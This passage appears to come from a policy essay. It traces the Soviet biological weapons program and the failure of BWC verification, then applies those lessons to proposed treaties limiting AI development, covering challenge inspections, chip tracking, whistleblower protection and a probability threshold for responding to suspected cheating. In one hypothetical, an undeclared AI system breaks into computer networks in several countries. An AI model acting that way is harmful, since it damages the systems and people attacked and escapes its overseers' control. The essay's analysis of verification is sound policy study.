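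American officials gave their own diplomacy much of the credit for the admission. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes one who told reporters in September that Gorbachev had "ducked" the issue, but that when Washington raised it with the new leadership "the results were dramatic". The official had an obvious interest in saying so. Britain and the United States had pressed Gorbachev on the subject for more than a year and got only denials, so pressure alone cannot explain the admission.

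Western pressure probably affected the timing and detail of the admission. Because of Vladimir Pasechnik's defection and the visits of January 1991, Bush could tell Yeltsin that the American government knew about the program, while Yeltsin's own military was still trying to hide it from him. Pressure mattered again in the summer of 1992. On 22 August the British foreign secretary and the American deputy secretary of state made a démarche after another defector reported that Pasechnik's old institute was still breaking the treaty. Less than three weeks later, Russian officials confirmed the program to both governments at a meeting in Moscow. According to Dybvik, this was the first time they had done so, seven months after Yeltsin had told Bush.

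### Alibek and the plant at Stepnogorsk

Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992. Pasechnik had run one institute, but Alibek had been deputy director of all of Biopreparat and could describe how its parts fitted together. He had also been on the Soviet side during the Western visits of 1991 and the return visit to the United States, and he confirmed that the Soviet hosts had set out to deceive the Western visitors.

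Alibek is a weaker witness on Sverdlovsk. The army ran Compound 19, so his account of the missing filter is second-hand, and investigators could not document the death toll he gave. He also built a second career on his knowledge. By 1998, when he testified to Congress, he was a program manager at Battelle, an American research contractor, and his memoir came out the following year. This doesn't mean he invented anything, but his claims need support from other sources.

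His general picture of the program does have that support. Wampler and Blanton summarize an unsigned September 1992 memorandum from State Department files, whose author had collected accounts from former Soviet participants. The participants also described a program that began using genetic engineering in the early 1970s and moved its research into civilian institutes under Biopreparat. The author had been collecting these accounts for years, so they cannot all have come from Alibek.

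The plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, provided physical evidence of the Soviet program. Moscow built it after the accident to replace the production lost at Sverdlovsk, and Alibek developed a more lethal strain of anthrax there. After Kazakhstan became independent in 1991, its government had little reason to guard Moscow's secrets, and in 1995 it let in a team of American scientists and officials. The plant could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

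A number like that is much more useful under the treaty's purpose test than anything outsiders learned from the 1979 leak, because it is very hard to think of a peaceful reason to be able to make hundreds of tons of anthrax. But the figure is an estimate of capacity, and the plant was meant to start full production only on orders from Moscow. Similar equipment can also make harmless products, so the case depends partly on what Alibek and others said the plant was for.

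The accident forced the Soviets to move their anthrax production, and they used the move to build a larger plant at Stepnogorsk. In 1989 American diplomats were still requesting clarification about Sverdlovsk, where, as far as outsiders can tell, production had ended years before.

### How the Trilateral Statement was meant to work

Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992 and published it on the 14th. Much of it lists steps that Russia said it had already taken: ending offensive research, dismantling experimental production lines, closing a testing site and dissolving the Defense Ministry department in charge of the offensive program. Russia also said it had cut the staff of its military biological programs by 50% and their research funding by 30%. These cuts are only partly reassuring, because half the staff and 70% of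 the research funding remained, with no explanation in the statement of what they were now for.

Russia then agreed that the American and British governments could visit any non-military biological site at any time. The visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make audio and video recordings. These terms addressed most of the problems with the January 1991 visits. After the first visits to Russia, Russian officials could make comparable visits to civilian sites in both countries.

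The terms for military sites were much weaker. The three governments promised only to set up a working group to discuss reciprocal visits to them. The agreement therefore did not require Russia to open Compound 19, the only laboratory known to have caused deaths, or the other army laboratories, which had done the most to turn germs into weapons.

An American official told Dybvik that he had left Moscow more confident that Russia's generals were following civilian orders on germ weapons. He was not sure, however, that the Russians at the talks knew everything that had happened over the previous twenty years, and this doubt turned out to be better founded than his confidence.

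### How it broke down

The first test was an inquiry in November 1992 at Pasechnik's old institute in St. Petersburg. Yeltsin had ordered Russian academics to conduct it and invited Western experts to watch, but the Western observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, and the observers went home frustrated. By January 1993 The Spectator was reporting signs that officials were disobeying Yeltsin's ban.

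In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams visited four more sites, at Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, reported five sites in Hansard (1994), probably because he included the St. Petersburg inquiry. Another minister, Tony Lloyd, later reported four in Hansard and declined to name them, citing commercial confidentiality.

Much of the trouble came from disagreement over what counted as a "site". At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organizations of interest occupied the same grounds. The Russians insisted on a legal definition that made a neighboring building a different site, and would open it only if the visitors gave up a visit somewhere else. Under a side agreement of May 1993, hosts could also limit sampling and recording to protect commercial secrets. At three of the sites, the visitors still found signs of activity since 1975 that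 were difficult to explain as civilian work, including large production lines in buildings hardened against attack and chambers for testing airborne germs. These findings matched what Pasechnik had told them but did not show whether the work had stopped.

The return visits, in February and March 1994, unexpectedly left the American drug industry hostile to foreign inspectors. The Russians chose two properties of the drug company Pfizer, an American animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, and a vaccine company in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally before it would admit the inspectors.

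Negotiators held talks on the military sites in London and Moscow during 1994. They drew up rules that limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its purpose beforehand. Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their own former weapons programs. Russia's eventual presentation on the Soviet program fell well short of what they expected. The three sides met once more, in October 1995, without result. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to his American counterpart, Warren Christopher, who did not reply. By then, Western inspectors had not visited any Russian military sites.

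Russia bears most of the blame, because it would neither open the military laboratories nor fully account for their past work. But Britain and the United States had agreed to reciprocal inspections, which let Moscow treat an inquiry into its own violations as an exchange between equals. They also wanted Yeltsin's cooperation on other subjects where a deal looked more likely, and apparently imposed no consequences for his refusal. Washington eventually stopped answering letters.

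The closest thing to a penalty came in 2002, when Russia's record on chemical and biological weapons led George W. Bush to refuse to certify that it was committed to its arms control agreements. American aid for dismantling Soviet weapons depended on that certification. This was an awkward penalty, because the aid paid for destroying weapons that Washington wanted destroyed.

### The generals' version

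Russian officers continued to deny what Yeltsin had admitted. In 1998, while Yeltsin was still in office, a newspaper interviewed Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, deputy head of the Defense Ministry directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. He said that professionals laughed at the newspaper stories about Compound 19, and that in 1979 the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. Alibek included the interview in his testimony to Congress, and Wampler and Blanton reprint it.

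His arguments against a leak are mostly weak. He said that people had fallen ill 50 kilometers away while nobody at the base had, but the cases at that distance were sheep and a cow, and the dead included people who lived in Compound 19. He also said that an outbreak from a single release would have ended in two or three days, a mistake that American analysts had once made too. The four strains in the victims' tissue were a better argument, though they fit the official story of a single batch of bone meal even worse.

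He then offered two explanations. In the first, workers had burned several infected cow carcasses in the furnace of a brick factory, and the spores had escaped through the chimney. In 1980, American analysts had considered burning meat as a possible source and decided that fire would kill the spores. If he meant the ceramics factory, it lay downwind of both military compounds on 2 April, so smoke from its chimney would not have reached the reservists at Compound 32. His explanation also abandoned the claim that the victims had caught anthrax by eating it.

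His second explanation was sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute. He said he had compared the institute's guilt, a natural epidemic and sabotage in a computer analysis, and that sabotage had scored highest. Nobody can judge this result without the data or the scoring rules. He had been deputy director of the institute since 1985, so he was not neutral.

In the interview, he conceded that a workshop at Compound 19 had made copies of small American bombs, which officers took to an island in the Aral Sea to study the clouds they formed. He said this happened well before the epidemic and was preparation for defense. That justification is harder to make for a bomb than for a germ, because the BWC separately bans weapons designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. But the treaty took effect only in 1975, and the workshop may have made its copies before then.

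Some critics of the military overstated the case against it. The Jamestown Foundation reported in 1998 that Lev Fedorov, a Russian environmentalist, thought the agent was a product of "biological engineering" rather than anthrax. American analysts were speculating that the Soviets had blended anthrax strains to defeat vaccines and antibiotics. The 2016 genome study supported neither idea.

### The verification talks

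While the Trilateral Statement was failing, the members of the BWC were trying to write inspections into the treaty. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its objections were already known, but according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002), few states had expected it to reject the whole negotiating format as well.

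American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefense. The Russian visits of 1994 had helped turn the drug industry against inspections. Experience in Russia gave some support to the argument about cheating. Western teams there had wider rights than most treaties provide and good defectors to guide them, but they still could not say whether Russia was complying.

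I would not call the visits worthless, however, and neither should anyone weighing the protocol.

The inspections confirmed much of what Pasechnik had reported. Russia later dismantled some equipment at Obolensk and converted the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk to other uses, though economic hardship may have had as much to do with these changes as the inspections did.

No other verification plan replaced the protocol, and in 2026 the BWC still had no binding declarations, visits or inspections. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Dando and Whitby (2025), who study biological disarmament at the University of Bradford, wrote that two decades had been "wasted" and that the treaty seemed unlikely to be strengthened quickly. They think that when the opportunity comes, the BWC will need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

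### The American judgment of Russia today

The US State Department (2025) concluded in its annual arms control compliance report that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating the BWC. In its view, Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program, which has since evolved. Russia has provided no evidence that it shut down the program's key activities, keeps the main military laboratories closed to outsiders, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.

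The department also pointed to multimillion-dollar renovations that continued in 2024 at a Defense Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, where scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. New laboratories would serve defensive research equally well, so the renovations are evidence of investment but reveal little about its purpose. The department made broader claims, including that Russia can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military objectives, but published no evidence for them. It noted that more information may exist at a higher classification.

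One of its complaints is that Russia has never revealed its military sites in its yearly declarations under the confidence-building measures. The Soviet Union named Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk and two others in 1987, so this can only be true of the declarations Russia has filed since.

Unlike in the 1980s, Washington has attached penalties to the charge. In May 2024 it sanctioned three Russian government bodies connected with chemical and biological weapons and four companies that supported them. It held no talks with Russia about the BWC that year. Moscow rejects the accusations. When an earlier edition of the report came out in 2021, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed it as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

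### Accusations in 2026

Russia has continued to make its own accusations since it used the treaty's complaint procedures against the United States in 2022. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev cited newly declassified American papers, including a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. The map meets the purpose test no better than the American evidence on Sverdlovsk did. In May, Russia's envoy in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to file its yearly declaration in 2026 as reinforcing the suspicion, but a missing form is very weak evidence of a weapons program. The same article describes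 the treaty as drifting "toward an arena for political accusations".

In February 2026 Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands made a more specific charge, blaming the Kremlin for killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs, according to Pandora Report (2026). Pandora Report gives the year of their statement as 2025, but Stricker (2026) was discussing the finding as news in February 2026. The BWC covers toxins, but Stricker, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called for inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which, unlike the BWC, has inspectors.

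In October an employee of a plague research institute in Siberia died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) reports that the State Department formally asked Moscow for more information. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that Washington accused Russia of neglecting its international health obligations. In 1980 Moscow had called the Sverdlovsk outbreak a health matter to avoid answering questions under the BWC, but this time the Americans based their questions on health rules. An accident in a public health laboratory would explain the death just as well as weapons work would.

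## Responding to ambiguous evidence of covert AI work

No treaty limiting AI development is in force, so the lessons of Sverdlovsk apply to agreements that researchers have proposed but governments have not negotiated. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 meeting in Washington without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two leaders did set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council wrote of AI. Neither quoted passage mentions a duty to answer questions or show evidence.

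The channel could still be useful if the first sign of trouble is an accident, because one government could ask another what had happened without publicly accusing it. In 1980, Washington publicized its first question to Moscow within a day.

### What the proposals provide for

Researchers have written much more about detecting covert AI work, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement that restricts it, than about how to respond to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) does not cover enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Six of the eight include challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to a suspected site, and five include protection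 for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and acknowledge that they do not specify a response.

The most detailed response provisions are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. It also forbids keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 high-end AI chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025.

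Under the draft, a party that suspects another must notify it. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first party can ask an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of forbidden work may take Protective Actions, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The Council reviews these actions afterwards.

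A deadline for answers would have made no difference in 1980, when the Soviets took only three days to blame infected meat. A more serious weakness of the draft is that the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation in the Security Council. A party that failed to win consensus could still ask more questions, impose sanctions or attack, but it could not inspect the suspected site.

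Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, deal directly with inconclusive findings. They list five responses of increasing severity:

- The suspicious party requests clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts.
- Inspectors concentrate on the doubtful site or company, with more interviews and more random checks. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount all the material at a plant, which is slow and expensive and gives the operator a reason to keep good records.
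- Inspectors use methods that the agreement would not normally allow, such as reading a company's code instead of running a test that reports only whether the company has complied.
- In an extreme case, the accused party switches off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation.
- The other parties impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, so that no one can add up many doubtful breaches into a large one.

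Washington never got beyond requesting clarification about Sverdlovsk. Most items on the RAND list would also need the suspect's cooperation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise calls for a graduated response, loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and for a decision on what should trigger closer scrutiny.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes the BWC among its case studies for AI, as a treaty without formal verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models, because they have inspectors. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Boris Yeltsin's admission as an example of a party confessing to a violation. In the pessimistic case he considers, great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking an AI agreement and would comply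 mainly to protect their reputations. The Soviet record gives little reason to rely on reputation, since the weapons program continued despite years of public accusations.

### What would resemble 1979

AI hardware, like fermenters and anthrax cultures, has both permitted and forbidden uses. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep running existing AI services on the same kind of chips it could use for an illegal training run. Even a data center may be hard to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady electrical load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital campus.

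The first sign of covert AI work could well be an accident. Suppose an undeclared AI system begins breaking into computer networks in several countries, and investigators trace the attacks to servers near a military research center. The host government could offer innocent explanations, such as that criminals had rented the servers or that a company had lost control of a permitted system during a test. Like the infected meat explanation for Sverdlovsk, these would be credible because such things do happen.

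Much of the evidence would also be secret. The MIRI draft relies heavily on the parties' own intelligence agencies, which would have sources to protect, as the CIA did. The suspect might well be the United States or China, where most frontier AI development takes place and which are both permanent members of the Security Council.

### What would differ

AI chips are much easier to count than germs, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can usually find a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could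 be deliberately hiding a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Nobody in 1979 had a count of Soviet fermenters like the count of chips an AI agreement could provide, so outsiders learned of the work at Compound 19 only because people died. Under such an agreement, a missing shipment of chips could give the other parties a reason to ask questions before anything went wrong.

A limit on training runs also avoids much of the difficulty with the BWC's purpose test, because a run of more than 10^24 operations would violate the MIRI draft whatever its purpose. Restrictions on research would bring the difficulty back. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in two leading AI models using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. He considers such a small amount of hardware effectively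 undetectable, and it also has many lawful uses.

The locations of the victims in Sverdlovsk formed a line that led back to Compound 19. Software leaves no such trail. A copied AI system can run anywhere, and the place where it does damage may reveal nothing about where it was trained. But an employee can copy records as easily as a government can delete them, so evidence of the work may survive.

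Private companies do much of the work on AI. Biopreparat only pretended to be a civilian organization, but an AI company may really be hiding its work from its own government, so a government that denied all knowledge might be telling the truth. The MIRI draft addresses this by making each party responsible for preventing forbidden work within its jurisdiction. That seems right for access, which inspectors need whether or not the government knew. When the other parties decide on a penalty, they should consider whether it knew.

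Covert AI work would also move much faster. Washington first asked Moscow about the outbreak eleven months after the spores escaped. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months and notes that one company has built a frontier data center in about four months. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by more than 60% in eleven months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build.

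### Triggers for access and the cost of refusal

For years Washington and Moscow argued about whether the BWC's duty to consult applied to the Sverdlovsk outbreak. An AI agreement could avoid much of that argument by listing in advance the evidence that entitles a party to access. The list might include chips that leave a factory and never reach a declared site, an undeclared building with the cooling equipment of a large data center, or an insider's account with supporting documents. The MIRI draft requires only "credible information" for an inspection, and a suspected party would probably dispute what counts as credible.

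A published list would show cheats what to avoid. It might also give a government a pretext for getting into a rival's data centers. Russia's accusations of 2022 showed how easily a government can make an allegation. The risk of pretexts seems more serious, because avoiding everything on a good list would be difficult for a cheat, and the parties could still act on evidence not on the list. The draft provides some protection against abuse by capping challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country and letting the inspected country reject individual inspectors. The parties could also agree that most triggers justify only a request for records, with an inspection to follow if the records are missing or inconsistent.

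Automatic triggers would also allow inspections without any government having to make an accusation. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection that the accused state may not refuse, but that no state has ever done so. This option may have deterred some cheating, but governments may also find it awkward to accuse one another.

A formal right of access means little if a state can refuse it without consequences. Moscow faced no specific penalty for refusing to discuss Sverdlovsk, but it agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar when Washington held up a strategic arms treaty over the radar.

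Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and presume that it hides a worse one. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of declared chips must turn them off if inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are doing. Doubt would then disadvantage the party under inspection, whereas under the BWC it mainly hampered the accuser. But the rule would not affect undeclared chips.

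Innocent parties also have reasons to refuse inspection. An AI company has even more to fear from inspectors than Pfizer did in 1994, because a thief who copies a trained system's files has the whole product. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips in the largest clusters for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. Baker and colleagues are hopeful too, but they say that much of this technology still has to be built and tested. Until it works, the first penalty for refusal should be modest, and the other parties should drop it if the suspect offers another way to answer the question.

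### Keeping the source apart from the purpose

The distinction between source and purpose that divided the American agencies in 1980 would also matter in an AI investigation. Proof that an AI system came from a particular data center, or that an undeclared data center exists, would not show what the data center's owners were trying to do.

Investigators who assess source and purpose together can easily let strong evidence about the source make weak evidence about the purpose look stronger than it is. Their readers also can't tell which conclusion a new fact has undermined. For example, the dispute over the Sverdlovsk death toll affected the American argument about purpose much more than the argument about the source, and separate estimates would have made this clear.

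Separating the questions risks delay. A suspect could admit to owning a data center, claim that it was for medical research, and spend a year discussing the claim. The MIRI draft avoids this by treating unauthorized development above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. It also prohibits any large enough group of chips outside a monitored facility, whatever the chips are doing.

A presumption is reasonable grounds for immediate access, and perhaps for making the owner turn the chips off. It is a poor basis for heavy punishment because it would treat a university that had failed to register a cluster the same way as a secret military project. Proof of the source should be enough to give inspectors access, and any penalty should depend on what they learn about the purpose.

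### Records and insiders

The autopsy evidence from Sverdlovsk survived only because Faina Abramova hid it from the KGB. The equivalent evidence in a data center would be logs of what the chips ran, who ordered the work and how much power it used. An operator could delete these logs in minutes. The MIRI draft allows officials to watch a suspected site and check people and vehicles leaving it while inspectors wait for access, but this would not prevent an operator from deleting the logs.

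An agreement could therefore require operators to keep such records routinely and to stop deleting them as soon as another party raises a concern. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data that passes through a large AI model would cost about 0.01% as much as processing it. They worry about confidentiality because the data may include medical records or state secrets, and they suggest deleting it within days if checks find nothing wrong. The data would then be gone if a concern came up months later.

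A partial solution is for the operator to give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors can later check that it is unchanged. A hash can't restore a deleted file, so an operator who fails to produce a hashed file should have to explain why. Hashes would not help with a hidden site, which would submit none, so investigators there would depend on someone who preserved evidence, as Abramova did.

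Insiders can also give the best evidence about purpose, as Vladimir Pasechnik did. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, cancels contract terms that would silence them and makes retaliation a violation. Scher adds that whistleblowers could also be paid. His model is an American program for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

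Paying for reports might attract false ones, and the intelligence failures over yellow rain showed that governments can badly misjudge even sincere witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may also see payment as a bribe to their citizens to betray their country, so asylum may be easier to negotiate.

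Most employees of a covert program may not know what the work is for, as was the case at the Soviet virus institute Vector. Baker and colleagues point out that builders, maintenance workers, suppliers and accountants might also know about an undeclared data center. These people could help establish that the site exists but would probably know little about its purpose. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, so fewer researchers may know what the work is for.

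### Outside experts and separate charges

American intelligence kept most of its Sverdlovsk evidence secret, so its errors lasted longer. Outside experts might have thought to check the airport's wind records, which the analysts apparently never did. An AI agreement could name a panel of experts from several countries in advance and oblige the parties to cooperate with it, so that a suspect could not simply decline talks, as Moscow did when Pugwash offered them in 1980.

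Such experts can be wrong. Matthew Meselson and Joshua Lederberg both found the tainted-meat explanation plausible when they could not check the Soviet doctors' evidence, and Meselson changed his mind only after his team got into the city. A panel would therefore need access to original records and sites, and it should include people who disagree.

Governments might reasonably refuse to show a panel anything that could identify an informant, but they could still share much of the rest, such as commercial satellite images, shipping records and the assumptions behind an estimate. The MIRI draft instead requires its technical body to pass everything to the United States and China, and lets the Council choose which other parties may see sensitive information. If those two countries accused each other, few others could judge who was right.

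The Reagan administration damaged its case on Sverdlovsk by combining it with the much weaker charge of yellow rain. An accuser in an AI dispute might likewise be tempted to combine good images of an undeclared data center with a single doubtful report that the army was using the site to develop cyberweapons. If the report proved false, the owner would use the error to discredit the images.

A state that commits many small breaches might escape punishment if other governments considered each one alone, so Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties. An accuser can present several findings together as long as it states its confidence in each one and says whether they come from the same sources, so that if one finding fails, the others still count.

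### When a response is worth making

Besides judging the quality of the evidence, a government must decide how much evidence it needs before acting, which depends on what it proposes to do.

Let p be the probability that the other party is breaking the agreement, B the benefit of responding if it is, and K the loss from responding if it isn't. Responding is better than doing nothing if the expected benefit, p × B, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − p) × K, which means p > K/(K + B). The table applies this formula to three responses. All the numbers in the table and the example that follows are invented, and one unit is the loss from asking an innocent government for data.

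| Response | K (cost if innocent) | B (benefit if guilty) | Worth making when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for data | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Inspection at short notice | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Heavy sanctions | 180 | 60 | 75% |

Even a weak suspicion can justify a request for data, which burdens an innocent party little and may reveal a good deal about a guilty one. Heavy sanctions require near certainty because they do great harm to an innocent party and to the accuser's own trade.

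Suppose analysts find an undeclared building that looks like a data center and put the probability of a violation at 10%. They should ask for data but not yet demand an inspection. If guilty parties would refuse the request 60% of the time and innocent ones 15% of the time, a refusal is four times as likely from a guilty party and raises the probability to about 31%, enough to justify an inspection. If the inspectors then find something nine times as likely under guilt as under innocence, such as a hall full of unregistered chips, the probability rises to 80%, enough for sanctions. A satisfactory answer to the request would have lowered the probability to about 5%, and the investigation could have ended.

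Without the two milder steps, the government can only impose sanctions or do nothing. At a 10% probability of guilt, sanctions have an expected value of 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 180, or −156, so it should do nothing. Even at 60%, when it believes the other party is probably guilty, the expected value is −36. The government also has no means of learning more, so its estimate may never change.

If only the inspection is missing, the government can ask its question, receive a refusal and arrive at a 31% probability of guilt. That is too high to ignore and far too low for sanctions. Asking again would help little, because a party that has refused once will probably refuse again, whether innocent or guilty. Washington was in a similar position over Sverdlovsk, with no right to inspect and no penalty that it thought the evidence could justify. The MIRI draft would leave China or the United States in the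 same position whenever the other blocked an inspection.

The example also shows why refusal should carry a heavy penalty. If the penalty led innocent parties to refuse only 5% of the time and guilty ones 50%, a refusal would be ten times as likely from a guilty party, and it would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to about 53%, instead of 31%.

A government that waits for better evidence may also need stronger proof to justify a response. If sanctions come after the forbidden system is finished, their benefit might fall by half, from 60 to 30, which would raise the threshold for imposing them from 75% to 86%. The Soviet program ran for decades, so evidence that arrived in 1989 could still be useful, but evidence of covert AI work might no longer be useful if it arrived after ten months.

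The formula becomes dangerous when people disagree widely about B. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would put the benefit of stopping it far above 60. If B is 10,000 and K is still 180, the threshold for sanctions falls below 2%, and almost any large country could be suspected that strongly. The same reasoning could seem to support a military strike on very weak evidence.

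However, a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so K would be enormous too. B should also count only what the heavy response would achieve beyond a milder one. If an inspection within a few days would stop the work just as well, attacking at once gains only those few days. A government that could count on such an inspection would have much less reason to attack on a 2% suspicion.
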